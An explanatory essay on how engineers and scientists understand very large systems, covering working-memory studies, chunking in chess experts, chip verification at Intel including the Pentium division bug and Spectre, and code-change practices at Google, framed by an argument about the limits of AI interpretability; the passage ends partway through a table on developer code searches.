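# How engineers and scientists understand systems too large for one mind, and what this implies for AI interpretability

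## How much one person can hold in mind, and why it matters for AI

Engineers and scientists work on systems that no single person fully understands. A modern processor has billions of transistors, one company's codebase can run to two billion lines, and the human genome is about three billion letters long. Groups of people can still check these systems, change them and predict much of what they do, because they divide the work, keep records and leave most of the searching to computers. Large AI models are a more recent example. Their developers can read every number inside a model but still cannot explain in detail why it gives a particular answer.

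One explanation for that gap points to the size of the human mind. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott argued that a model of terabytes probably has no explanation short enough for a person to take in. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want an explanation of a model that they can grasp and work with, ideally within one person's limited short-term memory. That leaves room for less than a kilobyte of text, or about a paragraph.
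2. A model's abilities reside in its weights, the numbers that training sets, and in today's advanced models these fill terabytes.
3. If a paragraph could capture what terabytes of weights do, engineers could probably build a far smaller and cheaper model to do the same job. That they need such large models suggests that no such paragraph exists.
4. A summary that short leaves out the rare cases, and rare cases are often where the danger lies.
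5. So an explanation in terms of a model's inner mechanism, both faithful and short enough to grasp, is probably out of reach, and the field should spend less on looking for one.

Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte is a billionfold reduction. Hendrycks and Hiscott support the third step of their argument by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. They hedge most of the steps ("may", "unlikely", "ideally"). Their other grounds include the field's results so far, which they consider poor, and a comparison with meteorologists, who forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules.

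### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. In a language model, the input numbers represent pieces of text, and the output numbers give the probability of each possible next piece. Layers of neurons lie between the input and output. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number for each piece of text the model processes. A simple kind takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. With inputs of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 1 − 1 + 2, so the neuron outputs 2.

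The weights, also called parameters, determine what the network computes. A training program sets them automatically. It starts with random values, compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The developers end up with a file of numbers that works but has no labels, comments or design document explaining what any of the numbers is for.

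Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Researchers look for the neurons, and the connected groups of neurons called circuits, that do a given job. This is often difficult because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

A person who read one parameter a second, day and night, would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion of them, and a thousand people sharing the work would still need 32 years. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which a computer reading five gigabytes a second can get through in under seven minutes. A computer can therefore do the bulk reading. The difficulty Hendrycks and Hiscott describe comes afterwards, when a person has to hold the findings in mind.

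### Seven items, or four

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and manipulate at one time. (Hendrycks and Hiscott's "short-term memory" can be treated as the same thing here.) The best-known estimate of its size comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which drew on experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), eight decimal digits, or five one-syllable English words drawn from a pool of a thousand.

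Miller concluded from those figures that memory is limited by the number of items, which he called chunks, and hardly at all by how much information each one carries. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a random word from the pool about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, someone who could recall seven digits, or 23 bits, should recall only two or three words, but people recalled five. A size in kilobytes is therefore only a rough guide to how much someone must hold in memory.

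Seven was probably too high. People can raise their scores by silently rehearsing a list and by grouping its items, and *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that prevent both. Some researchers showed people so many things at once that nobody had time to group them. Others had participants keep repeating a single word while the items appeared, so that they couldn't rehearse. People in these experiments held about four chunks, with averages between three and five. Miller did not object to the lower figure, and wrote in emails later published in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) that he had known of a span of about four even in 1954. He suspected that people usually reached seven by combining the beginning of the list, which they had rehearsed, with the end, whose sound they still remembered.

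Psychologists still disagree about what kind of limit working memory has. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2024) describes the two main positions. One is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, roughly four, and people guess at whatever did not fit. The other is that people spread a shared resource over any number of items and remember each item less precisely as the list grows. Psychologists have not settled on the number either. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one, though the difference hardly matters when an AI system has a trillion parameters.

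### Variables that depend on one another

Repeating a list is a poor test of understanding a system, because the parts of a system affect one another. In *How many variables can humans process?*, the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) used a better test. They asked people to interpret statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, two variables interact. If that difference is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact, and the sentence describing them is already hard to follow.

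The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of invented results next to an incomplete description, which they had to complete to match the graph. The problems involved two, three, four or five variables. The team timed the answers and asked how confident people were in them. Each variable had two values, so a two-way interaction took four bars, a three-way eight and a four-way sixteen. To control for the amount of material, the team compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. Both sides of each comparison then had the same number of bars but differed in how many variables a person had to relate at once.

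Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions these practised people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports one remark about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford also warned there that people at work with too many variables to consider may slip into a simplified version of the task that ignores some of them, and make the wrong decision as a result.

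A study of thirty people solving one type of problem cannot establish that the limit is exactly four, but the result agrees with Cowan's figure, which comes from quite different experiments.

The team had to work hard to produce the effect, because people normally break a difficult problem into pieces. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the study, gives the example of a baker for whom creaming butter, sugar and egg is one step. Unfamiliar interactions are hard to simplify this way, because nobody can describe a four-way interaction correctly while ignoring one of its variables. Four items cause little trouble when people can take a problem piece by piece. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022), Du and Sun gave 220 students statements such as "B is less than G" and asked them to put three or four letters in order, without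 notes or a time limit. The students averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, presumably because they could place the letters one at a time.

So how hard a system is for one person to understand depends less on how many parts it has than on how many that person must consider together. People may be able to manage a billion parts if they can examine a few at a time, but five parts that all depend on one another may be too many for someone who is new to them and has no pencil and paper.

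### What chess masters remember

People can hold more in working memory by chunking, which means treating a familiar group of items as one item. In an example that Cowan uses, the twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS are too many to hold separately, but a reader who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember.

People can build chunks deliberately, but it takes practice. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith taught himself to rename every three binary digits as a single digit from 0 to 7, so that 101000100111001110 became 504716. Smith could recall twelve of the new digits, which represent 36 binary digits, and with larger groups he reached about 40. Volunteers who had studied such schemes for five or ten minutes improved by less than Miller and Smith expected. Miller thought they translated too slowly and lost part of the next group while still working on the last.

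The classic study of chunking in experts, *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), tested a master, a strong amateur (a "Class A" player) and a beginner. Each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. In middle-game positions, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A generally better memory would have helped on the random boards too, so the master's advantage must have come from recognising arrangements that occur in real games.

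Chase and Simon also tried to identify the individual chunks. They recorded when players placed each piece and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual defensive cluster around a castled king, and groups of pieces of one colour. On their account, working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the player uses the label to fetch the details from long-term memory.

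The researchers had expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger, but the master averaged 7.7 per position, the amateur 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. The master may have grouped chunks into still larger units, or worked out some of the pieces from general knowledge of how such positions look. The study could not distinguish between these explanations, and it had only three participants. Later work has modified its findings without overturning them. Strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, and when players rebuild positions on a computer screen, masters mostly recall no more than three chunks, some of them very large.

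Expertise therefore lets a person hold more in mind, but only up to a point, because the number of chunks stays small however much each one contains. The person must also have already stored those chunks in long-term memory. In chess this takes years of practice, and a master is usually estimated to have stored about 50,000. Chunks help only with material that contains familiar patterns, as the random boards showed.

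Readers rely on chunking to take in even the paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott allow for an explanation. A kilobyte of English is around 170 words, while Miller's listeners could repeat only five unrelated words. Readers cope because they already know the words and the kinds of sentence they come in. No one is that familiar with the weights of a neural network. It is also unclear whether the weights contain recurring patterns that people could learn to recognise. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the idea that a model reasons by processes a human could grasp as an assumption.

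### Three things people call understanding

Some of the disagreement about whether anyone can understand AI models comes from using one word for three different achievements.

Individual comprehension means that one person can explain a whole system and predict its behavior without help. A good mechanic understands a bicycle this way. The experiments on memory are directly relevant because they measure how much one person can keep in mind unaided.

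Tool-mediated understanding is the ability of people with tools and records to answer questions about a system that none of them could answer unaided. For example, when a program starts to crash, a team with a record of every change and a tool that reruns old versions can find the change responsible in an afternoon, even if nobody on the team has read more than a fraction of the program. Each person still has a working memory of about four chunks, but can use the tools and records to find the few things they need to look at next.

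People can also verify that something is correct without knowing why it is. Anyone with patience can multiply 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and confirm that the product is 2⁶⁷ − 1, but the multiplication doesn't show why that number has those factors or how anyone found them.

The short-term memory step in Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument concerns individual comprehension. Experience with other large systems can help decide how much of their conclusion applies to groups with tools. A useful comparison of chips, codebases, proofs, genomes and AI models starts with which questions people can answer about each. A field may be good at predicting what one part will do if another fails but unable to explain why the whole system works, or the reverse. It also matters who can answer (anyone with the right training, a handful of specialists, or only an organisation), which tools they rely on, and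 how they check their answers, because a tool can be wrong and an explanation can be persuasive but false. Something always goes undetected or unexplained, such as faults that no test triggers, code or DNA whose purpose nobody can state, or behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody thought to try.

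## Chip verification: checking circuits with billions of transistors

Chip companies try to find their mistakes before manufacturing because nobody can patch a transistor afterward. For an advanced chip, one set of masks (the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon) costs tens of millions of dollars, and printing a corrected version adds months. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) gives these figures and also reports that AMD's MI455X, a current AI accelerator, has 320 billion transistors on twelve pieces of silicon.

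Engineers look for the mistakes through verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, a statement of what the system is supposed to do. Chip projects spend about half their time on verification.

### Four descriptions of one adder

Most modern processors contain a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, which are whole numbers written with 64 binary digits. Engineers describe such a circuit at four levels, each more detailed than the one above.

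| Level | The adder at this level | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A sentence: the output is the sum of the inputs, without any carry out of the 64th place | People review it |
| Hardware description code | About one line, roughly "sum = a + b" | Simulation, and proof for some blocks |
| Logic gates | About 320 gates in the simplest design, with the wires between them | Equivalence checking against the code |
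| Layout | Shapes on many layers that form roughly 1,800 transistors and their wiring | A program recovers the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the gates |

Hardware description code looks like a computer program, but it describes a circuit. Engineers usually write it at the register transfer level, where the code specifies which stored values move where at each tick of the chip's clock, and what happens to them on the way. The code doesn't specify gates, the tiny circuits that each turn one or more bits into a single bit (an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1). A program called a synthesis tool chooses the gates from a library of ready-made cells, and other programs place the cells on the chip and wire them together. People once did this by hand. For the Intel 8080 of 1974, technicians cut the layers of the circuit out of red film with craft knives.

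Each level is an abstraction, a description that leaves out detail its user does not need. An engineer writing the code for an adder can mostly ignore transistors. But details at a lower level can still affect a higher one. If a signal in the layout arrives too late for the next clock tick, somebody may have to restructure the code.

Teams also divide a chip into blocks. Each block has an interface, which states the behaviour other blocks can rely on, so engineers can use the block without looking inside it. In most large chips, according to Wong and colleagues, a company writes only 20 to 30 percent of the code from scratch and takes the rest from earlier projects or outside suppliers. The factory also provides designers with an interface, a set of files that describe how its transistors behave electrically, but even its biggest customers never see the recipe for making the transistors.

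### Equivalence checking

All this works only if the levels agree. A synthesis tool tries thousands of ways to build the same function, and a bug in it could change what the circuit computes without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore run an equivalence checker, a program that proves two descriptions give the same outputs for every possible input.

The carry in an adder is a small example. Adding one column of binary digits involves three bits: *a* and *b* from the two numbers, and *c*, the carry from the column to the right. The code may define the new carry as 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. The synthesis tool may build it as "*a* and *b* are both 1, or *c* is 1 and exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1". A person has to think for a moment to see that the two definitions agree, but a computer can try all eight combinations of the bits.

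Larger pieces have too many combinations to try, so the checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits, adds a gate that outputs 1 if their outputs differ, and uses a satisfiability solver to search for an input that produces a 1. A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. It picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also records which choices caused the contradiction and never repeats that combination, which can rule out an enormous number of cases at once. If the solver finds an input on which the circuits differ, engineers have a concrete example of the bug, and if it proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent.

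A whole chip is too large for a solver to compare at once, so the checker first pairs each register in the code with its counterpart in the gate-level description. Registers store bits between clock ticks. The checker then only has to compare the logic between one set of registers and the next, one output bit at a time. Engineers repeat the check after each major transformation of the design and after every late repair. They can then reason about the code and trust that the gates match it, without reading the gates.

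No such program can compare the code with what the company wanted. Specifications are largely prose, and if an engineer misreads a sentence, the tools will reproduce the mistake in the chip. Most verification work therefore consists of checking the code against the specification.

### How a team checks one block

A chip might contain a queue that holds up to eight requests while another part of the chip is busy. Hand-written tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so engineers write rules for legal input, such as valid addresses and message formats. A program then generates millions of random inputs that follow those rules. The queue and a simpler model of it receive the same inputs, and the program reports a bug whenever their outputs differ.

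Engineers also add assertions, statements that must always be true, such as "a full queue never accepts another request". An assertion fails when the error first occurs, which may be thousands of clock cycles before any output is wrong.

Engineers decide when they have tested enough by using coverage measures, which record what the tests have exercised. Code coverage counts the lines and branches that have run at least once, and the signals that have switched between 0 and 1. Functional coverage tracks which situations have occurred from a list that engineers want to test, such as a queue filling up just as an interrupt arrives. Tests cover most of the list quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of targeted work.

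High coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds. A test can run a line of code without checking the result, and the list of situations to cover contains only those that somebody thought of. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009) that engineers rely on random tests aimed at the listed situations to hit most of the others too. They still consider the method very powerful in practice.

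Simulation is also slow. When Intel was developing the Core i7, a simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock ticks per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. Kaivola and colleagues estimated that all the simulation done on a large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of the real chip's running time. Emulators, which load the design into large arrays of reprogrammable chips, run about a thousand times faster than software simulation and can start an operating system. Siemens (2026), which sells such equipment, announced in April that it and Nvidia had run tens of trillions of ticks in a few days on similar prototype hardware. A finished chip running at two gigahertz gets through twenty trillion ticks in less than three hours.

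Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design for all possible inputs, rather than testing examples. For control logic, engineers often use model checking. For example, a queue with room for eight requests has to track the position of its oldest request (eight possibilities) and how many requests are waiting (zero to eight), which makes 72 states. A model checker starts from the empty queue, tries every combination of requests arriving and leaving, and records each state it reaches. When it finds no new states, it has covered everything the queue can do. If the queue can accept a ninth request while eight are waiting, the checker prints the sequence of events that leads to the error.

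Every extra bit of storage can double the number of states, so a block with a thousand bits may have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, far more than any computer could list. In bounded model checking, a satisfiability solver looks for any sequence of, say, 20 clock ticks that breaks an assertion. This finds many bugs, but a clean result rules out failures only within those 20 ticks. To prove that the assertion always holds, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every tick. Finding an invariant strong enough for the proof often takes a person who understands why the block works.

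### Why nobody can test an adder completely

Two 64-bit numbers can form 2¹²⁸ different pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers, each testing a billion pairs per second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

A proof can cover every pair with very little work because it can follow the structure of the circuit. The simplest adder has 64 identical stages, one for each column of digits. A stage is correct if

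*a* + *b* + *c* = 2 × (carry out) + (sum bit)

and anyone can confirm this in the eight possible cases. With three 1s, for example, the total is 3, which is 2 × 1 + 1. Now suppose that the first *k* stages give the right total for the lowest *k* digits, including the carry. One more correct stage adds the next column and passes on the right carry, so the first *k* + 1 stages are right too. Since the first stage is right, all 64 are. Real processors use faster adders that work out many carries at once, and an equivalence checker can compare those with the simple chain.

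Symbolic simulation automates much of this. An ordinary simulation puts a 0 or a 1 on every wire, while a symbolic one puts variables on the inputs. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* then outputs the formula "*a* and *b*". Each output of the circuit becomes a formula that covers every possible combination of input values, and the computer compares that formula with the one from the specification.

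The formulas can become enormous. Verification programs often store them as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test one bit at a time and end in 0 or 1. If two formulas always agree, their diagrams are identical in their most compact form, provided both test the bits in the same order. That order can greatly affect a diagram's size. For a circuit that checks whether two 64-bit numbers are equal, the diagram needs only 194 boxes if it tests the first bit of both numbers, then the second bit of both, and so on. If it tests all of one number before starting on the other, it needs a separate path for every possible first number, and the total rises to about 55 billion billion boxes.

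Computers also have a limit on how many things they can take into account at once, but it is vastly higher than the four or so variables that Halford's participants could relate. No order of the inputs keeps the diagram for multiplication small, and neither would a larger human memory, so engineers have to split the problem into steps themselves.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel began to take proof seriously after an expensive mistake in 1994. The Pentium processor, released the year before, divided numbers by a method called SRT, which resembles school long division but picks each digit of the answer from a lookup table. A digit can be slightly wrong because the next one can be negative and correct it. In decimal, someone dividing 87 by 3 could guess 3 as the first digit, find that 30 × 3 is 3 too many, and correct this with a second digit of −1, since 30 − 1 = 29. The Pentium worked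 in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2.

The table had 2,048 cells, and those that the method was never supposed to reach contained 0. Five of those cells could be reached and should have contained 2. Later digits cannot make up for a 0 in place of a 2, so any division that reached one of the five cells gave a wrong answer. Intel blamed a script error for the five missing entries. Ken Shirriff, who read the table off the silicon with a microscope, disagrees in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). He found 16 missing entries, 11 of which happened to do no harm, and traced all 16 to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table.

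Random tests had little chance of finding this flaw. Intel (1994) estimated that it affected one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, so a billion random divisions would have had about a one in ten chance of hitting it. Intel's own testers found it in May 1994, after the chip had gone on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, noticed that three Pentiums gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441 while his older computers got it right. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked, and its 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million.

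One person could check a table of 2,048 cells in a day or two. The mistake was the unproven belief that division could never reach certain cells. Intel started proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit in 1996, according to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019).

### Replacing tests with proofs in the Core i7

About a decade later, Intel went further with the Core i7 and made formal proof the main check for its execution cluster. This component carries out the calculations for every microinstruction, one of the simple steps into which the processor breaks a program's instructions. Kaivola and colleagues had to turn the existing specification, which filled two volumes of prose for the instructions alone, into precise definitions of more than 2,700 microinstructions. For each one, and for each port through which it could enter the cluster, they then proved a statement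 of this form:

assumptions ⇒ result = specification(microinstruction, source data)

A single microinstruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. The proof covers all of them, as long as the assumptions hold.

The assumptions also took a lot of work. The team proved those about the inside of the cluster using an invariant with roughly 800 parts. The proofs did not cover the rest of the chip, so the team turned the assumptions about it into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the full chip, and had to correct many of the assumptions as a result.

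The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working on it at a time. The team was about the size of an ordinary testing team for such a component, or slightly larger. A new processor design typically involves more than 500 engineers for two or three years. Intel still used simulation for early checks of the cluster but dropped coverage-driven testing of it.

Three bugs in the cluster reached silicon, the fewest for any cluster in the design, and full-chip tests found two more that the proofs had missed. The team had not yet finished the relevant proof for two of these five bugs, and the formal specification was wrong for the other three. One of the wrong specifications and the code it described both came from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so the proof showed only that they matched each other.

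People still had to understand the design to prove things about it. Symbolic simulation handled most microinstructions directly, but a person had to break the proofs for multiplication, division and several others into steps. The two skills the team found hardest, predicting how decision diagrams would grow and finding invariants, were "still something of a black art". But each verifier could work on one piece at a time, and once a proof existed, computers reran it automatically as the design changed.

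### How often the first chip works

The best-known figures on the wider industry come from surveys by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA. Siemens EDA writes the questions and analyses the answers, but it also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in results that show verification to be hard. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives figures from earlier surveys of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022.

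The long decline is less certain than it appears from those numbers. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that figures from before and after 2024 are not directly comparable, because the survey changed how it recruited participants that year. However, the company's own report on the 2024 survey, Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), still describes the old method of recruiting from industry lists. The results for 2024 and 2026 are easier to compare, though 5% of the 320 custom-chip respondents in 2026 is only about 16 people.

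A failed first attempt seldom means a failed product, because the company can find the fault in the first chips and make a corrected version. Survey respondents reported problems with firmware, power, timing and security as well as logic errors. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presented the results, warns that they do not establish any single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more failures now come from interactions between parts that different teams have checked separately, and that nobody states some of these interactions until the first chips are running. That would be a weakness of dividing the work, though the survey cannot show how much of the decline it explains.

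Verification took roughly half of project time in 2026, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Siemens had earlier reported 53% for 2018, little changed since 2012. Wong and colleagues report that verification can take up to 70% of total effort, depending on the design. The share of project time hardly changed between 2012 and 2026 even though chips grew a great deal, presumably because better tools and reused blocks saved engineers much of the extra work.

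### AI agents

Toolmakers have started to add AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. By 2025 Siemens EDA had developed a suite of verification tools that used agents. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trial projects, but only 9% said they had integrated it broadly. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) counts older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the larger figure does not measure the use of agents. The most common uses of AI were finding the cause of failures, writing tests and analysing coverage.

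The startup ChipAgents, whose agents check and optimise chip designs, reported in August 2026 that more than 120 companies had adopted its technology (Darth Sahara, 2026, *ChipAgents привлекла ещё $60 млн на ИИ-платформу для проектирования чипов*). In September, the large toolmaker Synopsys announced seven specialised agents for chip development and planned a general release by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Agents still do poorly on the hardest work: the best one on a chip-design benchmark from Nvidia and ChipAgents used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model and scored 16.6% (The Information, *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*).

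The existing checks catch many of the mistakes an agent could make. A false invariant makes the proof fail, and tests that add nothing do not raise coverage. A mistaken specification is more dangerous, because a proof would confirm the wrong behaviour, as happened with the Core i7.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 several groups of researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that let a program read secrets it has no right to see. Both exploit the habit fast processors have of working ahead. When a program reaches a decision that depends on slow data, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on, and if the guess was wrong, it discards the results. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a list before reading it. A Spectre attack on that program goes roughly like this:

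1. The attacker requests legal positions many times, so that the processor's prediction circuits learn to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker then requests a position beyond the end of the list, where there is a secret byte, say the number 83. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the byte and uses it to look up entry 83 in a second table.
3. The check fails and the processor discards both results. But a copy of entry 83 stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
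4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back fastest, which reveals the secret.

Meltdown works similarly, but it reads the operating system's memory directly, in the brief moment before the processor enforces the rule against it.

The processor meets its instruction set's specification throughout, because its registers and memory hold the required values after each instruction. The specification leaves speed to the designers, so no rule prohibited a secret from affecting how long a later read takes. An engineer could prove every microinstruction correct without learning anything about the leak. McLellan writes on the blog of the toolmaker Cadence that the problem had been in plain view for 20 years.

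Limited working memory doesn't explain that delay well. The attack has only four steps, and processor designers already knew about guessing, caches and timing. They had treated timing as a performance issue that a description of correct results could leave out.

Once engineers had stated the missing property, they could use their tools to look for violations. One way to state it is that if two runs have the same public data but different secrets, an outsider must not be able to tell them apart. In *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), Bar Kama and Kaivola adapted symbolic simulation to search Intel's execution cluster for leaks, and found potential ones that nobody had known about. By then, according to the paper, Intel had been formally verifying its execution clusters as standard practice for two decades.

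## Large codebases: how thousands of programmers change one program

A chip's design is fixed once the chip is manufactured, but programmers keep changing a large program for decades. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) describes one of the largest. In January 2015, Google kept most of its software in one shared collection of about two billion lines of code. On a typical workday, its more than 25,000 developers made 16,000 changes to the collection, and automated systems made another 24,000.

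Google's programmers changed about 15 million lines of code a week in 2014. Someone who read a line a second without sleeping would cover only about 600,000 lines in that time, so no one could read every change, let alone understand the whole codebase. Programmers therefore need ways to change one part safely while knowing little about the rest.

### Hiding a decision inside a module

Programmers divide a large program into modules, parts that different people can write separately. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program to work out where the divisions should go. For each word in a line of text, the program makes a copy of the line starting from that word. It then prints all the copies in alphabetical order, so a reader can find "green apples" under either word.

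The conventional design has separate modules for reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing them. These modules all work directly on the stored text, so each module's programmer has to know that the program stores four characters in each memory location and puts a special character at the end of each word.

Parnas's alternative adds a module that only stores lines and handles requests about them. CHAR(2, 1, 3) returns the third character of the first word of line 2. If line 2 is "green apples", it returns "e".

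Suppose the text becomes too long for the computer's memory, and a programmer decides to keep most of it on disk. This means changing every module in the conventional design, but only the storage module in Parnas's. CHAR(2, 1, 3) still returns "e", so the person who wrote the sorting module doesn't need to know about the change.

Parnas called this information hiding. Each module hides one design decision that is likely to change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. Parnas pointed out that both designs could produce the same running program, so they differ in how much each programmer has to know. The evidence in the paper is modest. One good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, the information-hiding design had worked in a class project, and Parnas said it was a subjective judgement that this design was easier to understand.

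Information hiding fails when programmers rely on details that the interface was not meant to guarantee. Nearly all of Google's developers can read nearly all of its code, and Potvin and Levenberg report that some come to depend on details inside other teams' modules, which those teams then have trouble removing. In 2011 Google made new interfaces private by default, so teams now have to choose to open them to others. Parnas found a related mistake in the alternative design. Its interface specified an order for the rotated lines that nobody needed, which ruled out some simpler ways to build the module.

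### Following one change

Suppose a mapping company has a function that returns the travel time for a route in whole minutes, and a programmer on another team needs the answer in seconds. The programmer has never seen the code and doesn't know who wrote it.

A programmer can find the calculation with code search, which works like a web search engine for the company's own code. Cross-references then show who uses the function. A program analyses the code in advance and links each name to the place that defines it and every place that uses it, so the programmer can get a list of, say, 300 callers without asking anyone. Abseil's *Code Search*, a description of Google's tool, lists other questions that programmers can answer in one or two clicks, including when someone added a piece of code and how much processor time it uses across all of Google's machines.

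One puzzling line in the function rounds each time value up to the next minute. The reason may be in the version history, which records every past change with its author, date and description. Here, the history shows that a colleague added the line four years ago because a display could show only whole numbers. Even if the colleague has left, the programmer now knows to check whether anyone still uses that display.

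If the programmer simply switched from minutes to seconds, a ten-minute trip would come back as 600, and a caller that still expected minutes would report ten hours. A type checker, a program that confirms that each piece of code receives the kind of value it expects, would not detect this mistake, because both answers are whole numbers. So the programmer defines a new kind of value, a duration, that code cannot use as a plain number. The type checker can then list every caller that would misread the new result.

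Google's programmers usually make a change like this by adding the new version beside the old one, moving the callers to it, and then deleting the old version. A tool called Rosie splits a large change into small ones, tests each separately and sends it to the people responsible for the code it changes. Because all the code is in one place, the programmer can confirm that no callers of the old version remain before deleting it.

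Automated tests check whether code that used to work still does. Each test runs a piece of code and compares the result with an answer that somebody wrote down, perhaps years ago. Potvin and Levenberg report that almost every change at Google triggers a rebuild of all the code that depends on it, and that another system automatically undoes changes that cause widespread failures. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, looks for known kinds of mistake. When Google's compiler team learns of a new kind of error, it can often add a warning and search the entire codebase for other cases, which helps programmers who have never heard of that error.

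Then an owner of the code has to approve the change. Every directory in Google's codebase has owners, usually the developers who work on it. The tools can show that the callers still work, but someone who knows the function's purpose has to judge whether it should return durations at all.

Staged release deals with conditions nobody thought to test. The old and new versions of the code both stay in the program for a while, and a setting determines which one runs. The team can turn on the new version for a small share of users and turn it off again within minutes if complaints or error counts rise.

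All this is expensive, because Google had to build much of the software itself and some of it uses a lot of computing power. Code owners also have limited time to review changes. By 2013 Rosie was producing so many simple changes that Google set up a committee to decide which large clean-ups were worth the trouble.

### What programmers look up

*How Developers Search for Code* (Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum, 2015) studied 27 Google developers for about two weeks, using their search logs and questions they answered as they searched. They made an average of 12 searches a day, with a median of 6. The follow-up, *10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 100,000 users of the same tool and found an average of 7 searches per workday, with a median of about 3. The original 27 were volunteers, mostly people the researchers knew, while the later logs include anyone who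 searched even once in three months.

Both studies asked people why they were searching:

| What the developer wanted | 27 developers (2015 study) | 1,286 developers (surveyed 2022–23) |
|---|---|---|
| To read code and understand what it does | 26% | 37% |
| An example of how to do something | 34% | 28% |
| The location of a particular piece of code | 16% | 18% |
| Why something fails, or what a change would affect | 16% | 9% |
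| Who changed a file, or when | 8% | 4% |
| Something else | 0% | 4% |

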